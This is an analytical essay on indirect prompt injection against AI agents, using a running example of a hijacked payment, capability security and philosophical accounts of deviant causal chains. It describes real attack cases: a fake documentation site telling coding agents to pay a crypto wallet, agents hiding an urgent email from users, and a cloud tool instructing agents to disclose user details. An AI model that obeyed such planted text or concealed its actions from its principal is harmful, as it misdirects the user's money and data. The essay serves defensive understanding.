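# When is a hijacked AI agent still acting on its principal's intent?

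## Agents, principals and text written by other people

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as programs that search the web, open a mailbox, edit a file or move money. It works for a person or an organisation, called its principal. A principal might ask an agent to pay a bill, answer email or find out why a program crashes. The request alone rarely contains everything the agent needs, so it also has to read other text, most of it written by people other than the principal.

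Emails, web pages and tool results are third-party content when they come from someone who is not the principal. Such content often changes what an agent does, and often it should. For example, an agent that looks up a telephone number is meant to dial the number it finds. But someone can write an email or a web page to make an agent do something its principal never asked for. When that works, the writer has hijacked the agent. A hijacked agent still uses the principal's accounts and passwords, and it may be halfway through the principal's errand. So it is not obvious whether its next action carries out the principal's intention, carries it out badly, or carries out somebody else's.

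### How an agent works

A compact formal description of an agent comes from He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper that proposes a defence against hijacking. An agent consists of a policy π, which is the language model, and a set of tools. At the start of step t the model receives a context:

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

Here T is the user's task, the As are the actions the agent has taken so far, and the Os are its observations, which are the results its tools have returned. The model samples its next action from the probabilities it assigns given this context, Aₜ ∼ π(· | Hₜ). An action can include prose, such as a line of reasoning, and tool calls, each of which names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software runs the calls and appends the results to the context, which becomes Hₜ₊₁. Then the model acts again. The loop stops when the model produces an action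 without a tool call, usually a final answer to the user.

For example, a user might ask an agent to pay Alice the 40 pounds she is owed. The model first calls the bank's payee search with "Alice" as the argument, and the search returns an account number. The model then calls the transfer function with that number and the amount. The bank returns a confirmation, and the model tells the user that it has paid Alice.

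By the time the model chooses the transfer, its context is one continuous sequence containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's sentence, the model's own first call and the bank's reply. Developers can mark where each piece begins and ends and train models to follow the marks, but the marks are also part of the sequence. In a web browser, the sequence quickly fills with strangers' text. Anthropic, which makes a browser agent, says that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or loaded script could carry malicious instructions. The same agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

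### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in content the agent reads during a task. The attack is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the user's request. In the notation of He and colleagues, the attacker alters an observation, so the next context is H′ₜ₊₁ instead of Hₜ₊₁, and the same policy π produces a different action. Nobody has tampered with the model or stolen a password. Zscaler, a security company, compares the technique to phishing, in which a fraudster writes to an employee and gets them to do the damage.

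Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns them against relying on the similarity. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's entry straight into a query, the visitor can enter a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query. They fix the query in advance and pass the visitor's entry separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the entry as an instruction, whatever it contains. This works because a database already treats instructions and data differently.

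A language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it. The model may act on that instruction just as it acts on the recruiter's. Developers can scan for hidden instructions, train the model to give priority to the recruiter, or label the CV as data. In his view, all of these impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

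David C therefore recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less access tricks into using its access on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful, and that they should assume an attacker who succeeds can do whatever the model's tools can do. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise denies that indirect prompt injection can be solved once and then left alone.

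Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5, a model from mid-2026, failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for the previous model. But these results cover only the attacks that somebody tried. A parameterised query stops a database from treating anything a visitor enters as a command, including entries nobody has thought of, and no one has an equivalent that works inside a language model.

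### Attacks and accidents in 2026

In 2026, Zscaler's researchers found a website designed to make AI agents send money (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Its owners had disguised it as the documentation of a Python library and pushed it up the search results. In text hidden from human visitors, they told any agent working on a coding task that it needed a three-dollar licence key to fix an error, and gave it instructions for paying a cryptocurrency wallet. The researchers tested their own agent on the site in a sandbox, running it with 26 different models in turn. It made the payment with four of them.

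There is no sign that an agent outside the sandbox paid. SC Media reported that the wallet had received some money, but never the sum requested on the site. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the scammers kept the price low so that the payment would fall within the spending limits people set for their agents. If so, the scam relied on the agent having permission to spend that much.

How often such attacks work depends heavily on who is attacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly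 which tool call they needed to trigger, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to what a scammer with a web page could expect.

In nearly all the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent email marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of a summary that looks complete. Users who see only that summary have no reason to object, so their silence is not evidence of consent.

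The outside text does not always come from a criminal. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a developer in China found Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool answering ordinary queries with instructions for his AI agent to disclose his login name, his public IP address, its task and the instructions it was working under. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer had chosen the tool himself, and the responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain. A principal can therefore have good reason to rely on a genuine tool even though its output contains someone else's instructions.

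### Six versions of one payment

Comparing versions of one small errand makes the important differences easier to see. In each version below, the agent can send money from the user's bank account to anyone. The user means to pay Alice, not Mallory, which is the traditional name for an attacker in writing on cryptography.

1. The user asks the agent to pay Alice and gives her account number. The agent pays that account.
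2. The user asks for the same payment but leaves out the number. A bank tool supplies it, correctly, and the agent pays Alice.
3. The user asks the agent to pay Alice. An outsider has planted text telling the agent to pay Mallory instead, and the agent pays Mallory.
4. The user asks the agent to pay Alice. The agent consults an invoice that an outsider has forged. The invoice contains no command of any kind; it simply gives Mallory's account number as Alice's. The agent pays that number.
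5. The user hands the agent a list and says "do everything on this list". An outsider has added the line "pay Mallory". The agent pays Mallory.
6. The user asks the agent to pay Alice. An outsider has planted text ordering exactly that payment, with the same amount and the same account. The agent makes the payment, and makes it because of the planted text.

Cases 1 to 3 are adapted from *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), which uses similar transfers to test whether the cause of an action reveals if the user authorized it. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the source of the account number. In both cases 2 and 3, the agent acts on something it read during the task, but in case 3 the money goes to a different person.

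Case 4 is hijacking without prompt injection, because the forger planted a false fact rather than an instruction. He et al. distinguish attacks that need a tool the user's task does not call for from attacks that only change the input to a tool the task already uses. The fake documentation site was the first kind, because fixing a bug does not normally involve a payment. Cases 3 and 4 are the second kind. Removing unneeded tools would not prevent either attack, because an agent asked to pay Alice needs the transfer function.

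Case 5 comes from an exception that He and colleagues make. They do not try to defend a user who leaves the agent's choice of action entirely to a file that outsiders can edit, because an attacker can then add an item to the file without having to trick the agent.

Something like Case 6 could happen in practice, even though an attacker gains nothing by ordering what was going to happen anyway, because people also write instructions for passing agents without meaning any harm. When Google searched an archive of the public web for planted instructions, it found pranks, some malicious attempts, and site owners asking AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. A user might well have wanted that context. Case 6 also fits awkwardly with the definition of hijacking, which requires that the principal did not ask for the result. The user did request this payment, but it came about in the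 same way as a hijacked payment.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Google's report warns that an AI system may follow an attacker's commands "instead of the user's original intent". This is clear enough as a warning, but it conflates at least four different matters when used to describe what happened in a given case.

One is the authority that the agent used, meaning what a program can bring about with the access it holds. In all six cases the agent used the same authority, reaching the user's account through the same transfer function. This identifies the account the money left. It does not by itself distinguish the payment in case 1 from the payment in case 3, although a long tradition in computer security, going back to Norm Hardy's story of a misused compiler, looks for the fault in how programs hold and use authority.

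What caused the action is a separate matter. Outside text influenced the payment in both case 2 and case 3. In case 2, the transfer would not have happened without the number in the bank's reply, but the user chose Alice as the recipient. As Ahad and colleagues point out about a similar example, the tool's contribution does not give it any control over who receives the money. In case 3, the planted text determined the recipient.

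Another consideration is what the agent was trying to do. In case 4, each step it takes is a sensible one towards paying Alice, and the money reaches Mallory because the invoice is false. Case 3 is harder to describe. The agent may have dropped the user's errand and taken up the outsider's, or it may have mistaken the planted text for a change of plan by the user, in which case it is still trying to do what the user says. The bank statement would look the same either way. Some would say that a language model does not try to do anything, and that such talk is shorthand for how it behaves.

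The last question is whether the principal authorized, or approved, the action. People can approve an action without specifying every detail, so the missing account number in case 2 does not invalidate the approval. The principal did not approve the payment to Mallory in case 3 on any reading. Case 5 is harder because the user's words cover every line on the list, but the user did not know that one of the lines was there.

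The answers can differ even within one case. In case 6, the agent used the user's authority to make a payment the user had approved, but it did so because a stranger had commanded it to. In case 4, the agent was trying to do what the user had asked, but it sent the user's money to someone the user had never agreed to pay.

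## The view that authority decides: the confused deputy and capabilities

Authority is the easiest of these four matters to inspect. A bank has to record who may move money out of an account, but nobody records what an agent was trying to do. Researchers who work on capabilities, a way of organising permissions that dates from the 1960s, argue that authority is also the right thing to inspect. In their view, programs are open to misuse when one party picks the target of an action and another party's permission allows it. If whoever picks the target must also supply the permission, it matters much less what anyone gets the program to do.

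These researchers mostly studied how to make programs secure, not whose intention an action carries out. But their work suggests that an action is the principal's own if the principal both chose its target and supplied the authority for it.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could name a file to receive debugging output.

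Hardy's colleagues had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The compiler wrote these statistics to (SYSX)STAT, a file in its own directory. To allow this, his colleagues gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The directory also held (SYSX)BILL, which contained the company's billing information.

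One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested write access. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse any name that began with SYSX, but the output code was older than that directory name, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output in it. It could refuse only the name (SYSX)BILL, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to modify the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy also argues that the output code was correct when the programmers wrote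 it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler its licence.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It was supposed to use the authority of the customer who ran it to write the debugging output, and the authority from its licence to write the statistics. But a request to open a file contained only a name, and the operating system granted the request if either authority was enough. "The compiler had no way of expressing these intents!" Hardy writes. Even if a compiler doesn't literally have intents, the programmers knew which permission each part of the code should use, and the system gave them no way to specify it.

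Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or select one of its two authorities before opening a file. With the customer's authority selected, a request to open the billing file would correctly fail. However, some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the engineers saw no obvious way to extend the call to permissions for things other than files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated. The last time Hardy wrote them out, he needed fourteen ANDs and ORs.

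He prefers to replace the names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit their holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for only one file in SYSX, the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler would use its own capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. A customer who knew only the name of the billing file would have no capability to hand over, so the compiler could not write to that file.

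Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. The company's systems were usually smaller than comparable ones built on access lists, even though its engineers had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage. Capabilities saved space by replacing many separate mechanisms.

### Joining designation to authority

Most systems store permissions in access control lists. Each file has a list of the users who may read or change it, and the system checks the list when a request arrives. Computer scientists often picture permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access control list is one column, and a program's capabilities are one row. The two systems are not equivalent, even though the rows and columns contain the same entries.

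Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this the Equivalence Myth. The table is a snapshot, so it leaves out the rules by which permissions change. It also omits designation, which is how a program identifies the object it will act on. An access list is attached to the file and refers to users, so the program needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a name, which anyone can learn. A capability points from the program to the file, and it can carry the permission with the reference. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

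They describe a further property as "no ambient authority". Authority is ambient when a program uses it without selecting it. Their analogy is a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix files work like this. A program requests a file by name without choosing which credentials to present, and the request succeeds or fails. Hardy's compiler also used its authority without selecting it.

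Keys would be an improvement, since the compiler could keep one for its own records and accept another from the customer. But a program that tries every key until one works is no better off than before. Miller and colleagues recommend, in effect, that the program label each key with its purpose when it receives it. This is easier when designation and authority cannot be separated, because a request to act on a file must then include permission to do so. The program can tell from the request what the permission is for.

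An access-list system could try to find out on whose behalf a program is acting. Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that this information gets lost once more than two parties are involved, because it does not carry over from one message to the next. Spiessens (2007), in *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, adds that it is unclear what the system should ask. If one person gives a task to a second, who passes it to a third, the third could be working for either of the others. Knowing who called a program also does not reveal why the program is about to use its own permissions.

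The agent that pays Alice has much the same problem as the compiler. It can send the user's money to anyone, and it designates the recipient by an account number, which any stranger can put in an email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this could go wrong when several agents work together. A user authorizes one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One of the messages contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on its own read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but not whether a stranger's email led to the call.

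### Why the deputy's beliefs should not matter

Capability researchers consider it a misunderstanding to think that a confused deputy needs better judgement, though the name suggests it. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Miller (2026) posted a chatbot's explanation of the problem to a mailing list, and Alan Karp objected to most of its advice. Karp had seen the same mistakes among people he works with on the safety of AI agents. They assume that the deputy has a bug, or that the cure is to clean up its inputs or trim its permissions. Karp defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else".

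Four months later, in July 2026, Karp asked in *Confused deputy* whether anyone had proved that such attacks cannot occur in a capability system. Mark Miller, first author of the 2003 paper, said in his answer that the attack, "despite the name, has nothing to do with confusing the deputy".

Hardy's story supports this view. A much more sophisticated compiler would still have received a file name with no indication of whether the customer was allowed to use that file. At best, it could have been programmed to guess when something was wrong, and a guess is a poor basis for security. Without a capability to the billing file, even a compiler that accepted every customer request could not have damaged that file.

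This argument is stronger when the deputy is a language model, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. If the user's money is safe only as long as the model interprets hostile text correctly, nobody can say in advance how safe it is. But an engineer can list the references the model holds and work out the worst it could do with them, without knowing how it will interpret the text.

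Intention still matters in this analysis, but it is the intention of the people who set up the system, not the deputy's. In a discussion begun by Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, Miller classed the confused deputy as one of many "excess authority" bugs, in which a participant gets more authority than intended. Another contributor, Rob Meijer, gave the example of lending someone a car. The lender intends the borrower to drive his pregnant wife to the hospital, but has no technical means to stop him from driving the car into a canal.

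Karp used the same discussion to distinguish permission from authority. Suppose only an administrator and a web server have permission to read a home page's file. Visitors to the site have no permission to read the file, but they have the authority to see its contents, because the server reads it and sends the contents to them. By the same reasoning, a stranger whose email can make an agent pay Mallory has authority over the user's money, even though the bank has never given the stranger any permission.

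Papers on AI agents have since defined the term differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls an agent a confused deputy when injected content manipulates it into using its authority for the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This covers the payment to Mallory in case 3. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that does something its own user has no permission to do, such as showing an employee everyone's salaries. The payment to Mallory would not qualify, because the user is allowed to spend the money.

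*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a definition closer to Hardy's story: a party that lacks some privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. But Karp's web server meets these conditions whenever it shows someone a page. A useful definition has to distinguish misuse from ordinary cases in which a deputy does something for people that they cannot do themselves.

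### A formal definition and its consequences

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), test the case for capabilities mathematically. They designed a small programming language in which each piece of code runs with a level of authority and each memory location has an owner. Code may write to a location only if its authority is at least as high as the owner's.

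They then gave the language two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks the code's authority whenever it writes to a location. Under capabilities, the system checks every value the code computes or receives, and halts the code if the value is a write reference that the code has no right to use. Both sets of rules stop code from writing where it lacks authority. But a program that stores such a reference without using it runs under access control and halts under capabilities. This shows that the two are not equivalent, which Miller and colleagues had argued informally.

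Next, Rajani and colleagues produced what they believe to be the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks. The program contains a gap, and the attacker can fill the gap with any code, which runs with the attacker's own authority. The attacker wants to change certain locations, called the interest set. Simplifying their notation, let E[a](r) be the final value in location r when the attacker fills the gap with code a and the whole program runs. Let A[b](r) be the final value in r when the attacker's code b runs alone. Each run starts from the same memory, and only runs that finish count. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every a and every r in the interest set, at least one of these holds:

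- *No control:* E[a′](r) = E[a](r) for every alternative attacker code a′.
- *Direct write:* A[b](r) = E[a](r) for some attacker code b.

In words, either nothing the attacker does affects the final value of r, or the attacker could have written that value without the deputy's help. There is no attack in the first case and no need for a deputy in the second. The definition compares only what is in memory at the end and makes no reference to what the deputy believed or was trying to do, which makes it a precise version of Miller's remark.

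Their model of the compiler illustrates the definition. The customer, who is the attacker here, has the lowest authority and the compiler has the highest. The customer supplies source code and a reference to the output location. Under access control, the customer can supply a reference to a location that only the compiler may write to, and the compiler will write there. Changing the source code changes what is written, so the customer has control over a location they could not have written to directly. Both conditions fail, so this is a confused deputy attack. Under capabilities, the customer cannot obtain a reference to a forbidden location. The customer could have directly used any reference they hand over, so the second condition holds and the attack is impossible.

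So far this agrees with Hardy, but capabilities do not prevent what Rajani and colleagues call a value attack. Here the deputy copies whatever is in location r′ into location r, and the attacker may write to r′ but not to r. If the attacker puts 42 in r′, 42 ends up in r. The deputy holds a legitimate capability to r and uses it exactly as its programmer wrote. The attacker has passed it only a number, not a reference. Rajani and colleagues suggest that this could represent an SQL injection, with a web server as the deputy.

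In another example, the attacker has even less control over what is written. The deputy reads a true-or-false value that the attacker controls, then writes 41 to a protected location if it is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, but the attacker decides which one it writes, and could not have written either directly. Capabilities do not prevent this attack either.

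Rajani and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of designation. In the compiler attack, designation is explicit, because the attacker gives the deputy a reference to the target. In the other two attacks it is implicit, because the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what happens to the target. Capabilities prevent attacks by explicit designation but not by implicit designation. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes capabilities for language-model agents, proves a related limit. A capability monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders.

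Capabilities can prevent every confused deputy attack in the small language, but only under conditions that Rajani and colleagues describe as extremely strong. Neither the high-authority code nor the initial memory may contain a write reference to any location that the attacker wants to change but cannot change alone. The deputy then never acquires such a reference, so it cannot misuse one, but it also cannot do any legitimate work with those locations. A payment agent that met these conditions could not make payments. Rajani and colleagues say the restrictions leave the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

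### Provenance and endorsement

They therefore look at provenance, a record of which sources influenced a value. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that contributed to it. Before the deputy writes a value to a location, the system compares the value's label with the authority of the location's owner and blocks the write if the label is lower. In the value attack, the number 42 came from a location that the attacker can write to, so it has a low label and the deputy cannot copy it into r.

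The simple version of this method tracks values only as the program copies them. It misses the true-or-false attack because 41 and 42 come from the deputy's trusted code. The full version also tracks the conditions on which the program's choices depend, so when the deputy uses the attacker's value to decide what to do next, everything it writes as a result counts as influenced by the attacker. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, with no restrictions on the programs.

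| Attack | Access control | Capabilities | Simple provenance tracking | Full provenance tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker hands over a reference to the target (compiler) | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attacker supplies the value that the deputy writes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attacker influences which value the deputy writes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |

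Full tracking also stops harmless programs, because it halts code that makes a protected write depend on a less trusted value even when no attacker is present. Agents make such writes all the time, since people use them to act on what is in their email.

The definition itself has a similar problem, which Rajani and colleagues illustrate by giving the compiler a billing file to maintain. The charge depends on the customer's source code, so the customer can change the billing file by submitting a different program, but cannot write to it directly. By the definition above, this is a confused deputy attack, even though billing is supposed to work this way.

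Their solution is endorsement, in which the programmer marks code that acts on someone else's input on purpose. The revised definition applies only to stretches of the program that contain no endorsed code. The code that calculates and records the charge is endorsed, but the code that writes the compiled program to wherever the customer says is not, so the original attack still counts as an attack.

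This is a sensible repair, but it shows that knowing who influenced what, and with whose authority, is not enough to tell the billing charge from an attack. The difference lies in what the programmer meant the code to do, and the programmer has to supply that information from outside. Endorsement also exempts the marked code from the definition, so the definition would no longer detect a mistake in the calculation that let customers set their own charges.

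### How to build a careful deputy

Miller and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and that removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but doesn't guarantee that anyone avoids it. In an example William Leslie gave Karp, a deputy puts all its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one by name. The names then work just as they did at Tymshare, so the deputy can still be confused. But if the deputy uses only capabilities that the client provides, the client must already have the authority to use whatever those capabilities designate. Leslie concluded that it is possible to build a deputy that nobody can confuse, but also possible to choose one that can be confused.

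Miller gave a similar answer, that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate resources. He admitted that many normal deputies do not meet such a strict requirement, but he thinks most of them are safe anyway, even if this argument cannot prove it. His rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids rights amplification, in which holding two capabilities together lets a program do more than it could with each separately.

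Spiessens worked out what one careful deputy has to avoid. His model has a client, the client's file, a deputy and the deputy's private file. He assumed that everyone else might do anything, and used a program to search for the greatest freedom the deputy could have without ever treating its private file as the client's. If the private file is an ordinary file, the deputy must not do four things with it. It must not send the private file to the client or return it as a result. It must not send it to the client's file, which could be a hostile program posing as a file. It also must not send the private file to itself, because it would then treat the file as something a client had sent.

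If the client already holds a capability to the deputy's private file and asks the deputy to overwrite that file, Spiessens does not consider the deputy confused, because the client could have overwritten it anyway. The mistake was giving the client that capability, and the deputy did not make it.

Defenders of capabilities can also dispute whether all of Rajani and colleagues' examples are confused deputy attacks. By Karp's definition, someone other than the deputy has to designate the resource. In the value attack, the deputy's own code designates it, and the attacker supplies only a number. On this reading, capabilities do prevent confused deputy attacks, and the value attack is a different kind of problem. That may well be the better use of the term, but capabilities still don't stop the attack from corrupting the database. The narrower definition also reduces how much the authority view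 explains, since much of what a hijacked agent does wrong is putting a stranger's data into an action it is allowed to take.

A language-model agent also resembles Leslie's example of how to fail. Developers give the model a set of tools, and it chooses among them by reading text, some of which strangers wrote. Turning each tool into a capability would not change this by itself. The user, or software acting on the user's instructions, would have to give the agent a narrow capability for each task, such as one that can only pay Alice 40 pounds. A stranger could then, at worst, affect whether and when she got paid.

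### What this view makes of the six payments

In case 1, the user gives the agent Alice's account number and the authority to pay. The target and the authority both come from the user, so the payment is the user's own.

Case 2 is harder than it looks because the account number comes from the bank's search tool. Karp's definition, taken literally, makes the agent a confused deputy, because it uses the user's permission on an account that something other than the user designated. No one would want that verdict. To avoid it, either the bank should return a capability for paying Alice instead of an account number, or someone has to endorse the search tool as a source the agent is meant to rely on. The payment then counts as the user's.

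The view is most convincing in case 3. An outsider chooses Mallory as the payee, the agent uses the user's authority to pay her, and the outsider could not have taken the money without the agent. The payment is therefore not the user's, whether the agent abandoned its errand or mistook the planted text for a change of plan. In either case, the attack would have failed if the agent had held only a capability for paying Alice.

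Case 4 gets the same verdict because the outsider again chose the account. The forged invoice contains a false statement instead of a command, but this difference affects only what the agent believes. A capability for paying Alice would protect the user here too, as long as whoever created it had the right account number. If they took the number from the forged invoice, the money would still go to Mallory.

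In case 5, the user tells the agent to do everything on a list that an outsider can edit. If the list contains names, the outsider designates Mallory and the agent uses the user's authority to pay her, as in case 3. But "do everything on this list" also looks like an endorsement, and the formal definition exempts endorsed code. The programmer who endorsed the billing code knew that customers would influence the charge, whereas this user did not know that an outsider could add a payment. Facts about authority cannot settle whether an endorsement given in ignorance should count.

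The answer in Case 6 depends on whether we judge the agent or the payment. The agent is vulnerable, because planted text naming Mallory would have made it send her the money, and the formal definition covers everything the attacker could have written. But the user chose Alice, the amount and the account, and supplied the authority to pay, so by this view's own test the payment is the user's. The test leaves out that the agent paid because a stranger told it to. Philosophers who study deviant causal chains would say that such a fact can decide whether someone's intention was carried out.

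## The view that the causal route decides: deviant causal chains

Someone can get exactly what they intended without bringing it about intentionally. Philosophers have discussed examples of this since the 1960s, and the usual explanation is that the intention caused the result by the wrong route. If that is right, a payment can reach the right person, in the right amount and with the account holder's permission, and still not carry out the account holder's intention.

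### The causal theory of action

The examples are objections to the causal theory of action, on which an action is intentional because of what caused it. Davidson gave the theory its modern form in a 1963 paper, which *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints with his later doubts. If a woman flips a switch to turn on the light, Davidson would explain her action by her desire to have the light on and her belief that flipping the switch will turn it on. He calls such a pair the primary reason for an action. In his view, the pair shows why flipping the switch appealed to her and also causes her to flip it.

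Many philosophers of the time accepted the first point and rejected the second. Davidson replied that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes he can get there. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Larry goes for the haircut. On Davidson's account, that is because the desire for a haircut causes him to go and the desire for cream soda does not.

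The woman at the switch also alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. She turned on the light intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally, although she did both with the same movement of her finger. Whether an action is intentional therefore depends on how it is described. A bank transfer can be both "a payment to the account on the invoice" and "a payment to Mallory", and someone may have intended it only under the first description.

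In its simplest form, the theory is that a person does something intentionally if and only if a desire and a belief that make sense of doing it cause the person to do it. The theory runs into difficulty because a desire and a belief can cause behavior in more than one way.

### Where a chain can go wrong

In a 1973 paper, Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so badly that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, so on the simple theory he let go intentionally, even though he never chose to.

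The same paper includes Daniel Bennett's example of a man who shoots at someone and misses by a wide margin. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead, acted on that desire and caused the death, but it seems wrong to say he killed the victim intentionally.

Philosophers call these routes deviant causal chains. The climber's chain goes wrong between his mental states and the movement of his hands, which John Bishop calls basic deviance. The gunman's chain goes wrong later, between the movement of his finger and its result, which is nonbasic deviance. Keil explains in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the difference matters because the gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at the victim, while the climber did nothing intentionally.

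Adding an intention to the causes does not help. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, repeats Alfred Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass of water to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass to the floor. Paul also explains how to invent more such cases, by describing an intention that causes an involuntary movement and then having that movement fulfil the intention by accident.

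In all these examples the person gets the intended result, and Keil insists on this condition. If the pigs had run the other way, the gunman would have failed to kill anyone, and explaining his failure would not require a theory of deviant chains. The condition matters for the payments to Alice because in three of the six versions money goes to the wrong person.

### Chains that run through another person

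When an agent pays a bill for a user, the user's intention leads to the payment through the agent's actions. The most relevant examples of deviant causal chains are therefore those that include a second person.

In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein describes two assassins sent by different agencies to kill the same victim. The first shoots and misses, but the noise wakes the second, who shoots the victim dead. The first assassin wanted this death and caused it, since the second would not have fired if he had stayed asleep. Even so, Bernstein thinks the first assassin's shot should count only as an attempt.

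She also compares what happened with what the first assassin had planned. A stampede is very different from a shooting, but in this example the victim dies of a gunshot, as planned, except that somebody else decided to fire the fatal shot. So events can follow a plan very closely and still reach the result by a deviant chain.

Christopher Peacocke describes a case in which a second person intervenes between intention and movement. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) discusses it at length. A neurophysiologist can tell what a patient intends from the state of the patient's brain, and on one occasion he decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry out the intention. The patient's arm then moves as the patient intended, and because the patient intended it. Peacocke still denies that the patient has acted, because he holds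 that people must originate their own actions.

He therefore excludes every chain that runs through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* criticises this as arbitrary, using Bishop's example of a patient who moves an arm while an assistant holds the wires that connect the patient's nerves. The chain runs through the assistant's deliberate action, but it is hard to deny that the patient moved the arm intentionally.

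Bishop's explanation is that the assistant keeps a connection open, whereas the neurophysiologist decides how the patient's body will move. In his view this remains true even if the neurophysiologist adopts a general policy of matching the patient's intentions. But a causal theorist cannot simply say that the patient has lost control, because control is part of what the theory is meant to explain. Bishop looks at feedback instead. People adjust their movements as they make them, using information about the position of their limbs. He proposes that a movement is someone's own basic action when three conditions hold:

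- The person has an intention to make the movement, and this intention causes it.
- The movement is sensitive to the content of the intention.
- If the process involves feedback, the feedback goes to that person's mind "if to anyone's".

When the assistant holds the wires, feedback still reaches the patient. When the neurophysiologist produces the movement, feedback goes to him.

Two opposite cases challenge the third condition. *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, a review of Bishop's book, describes a helper who holds two ends of a nerve together and has to adjust his grip as the patient moves. He receives feedback, but he is still only helping. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes a case in which the neurophysiologist passes all his information on to the patient. The patient then knows everything about the movement, but someone else still decides whether it happens.

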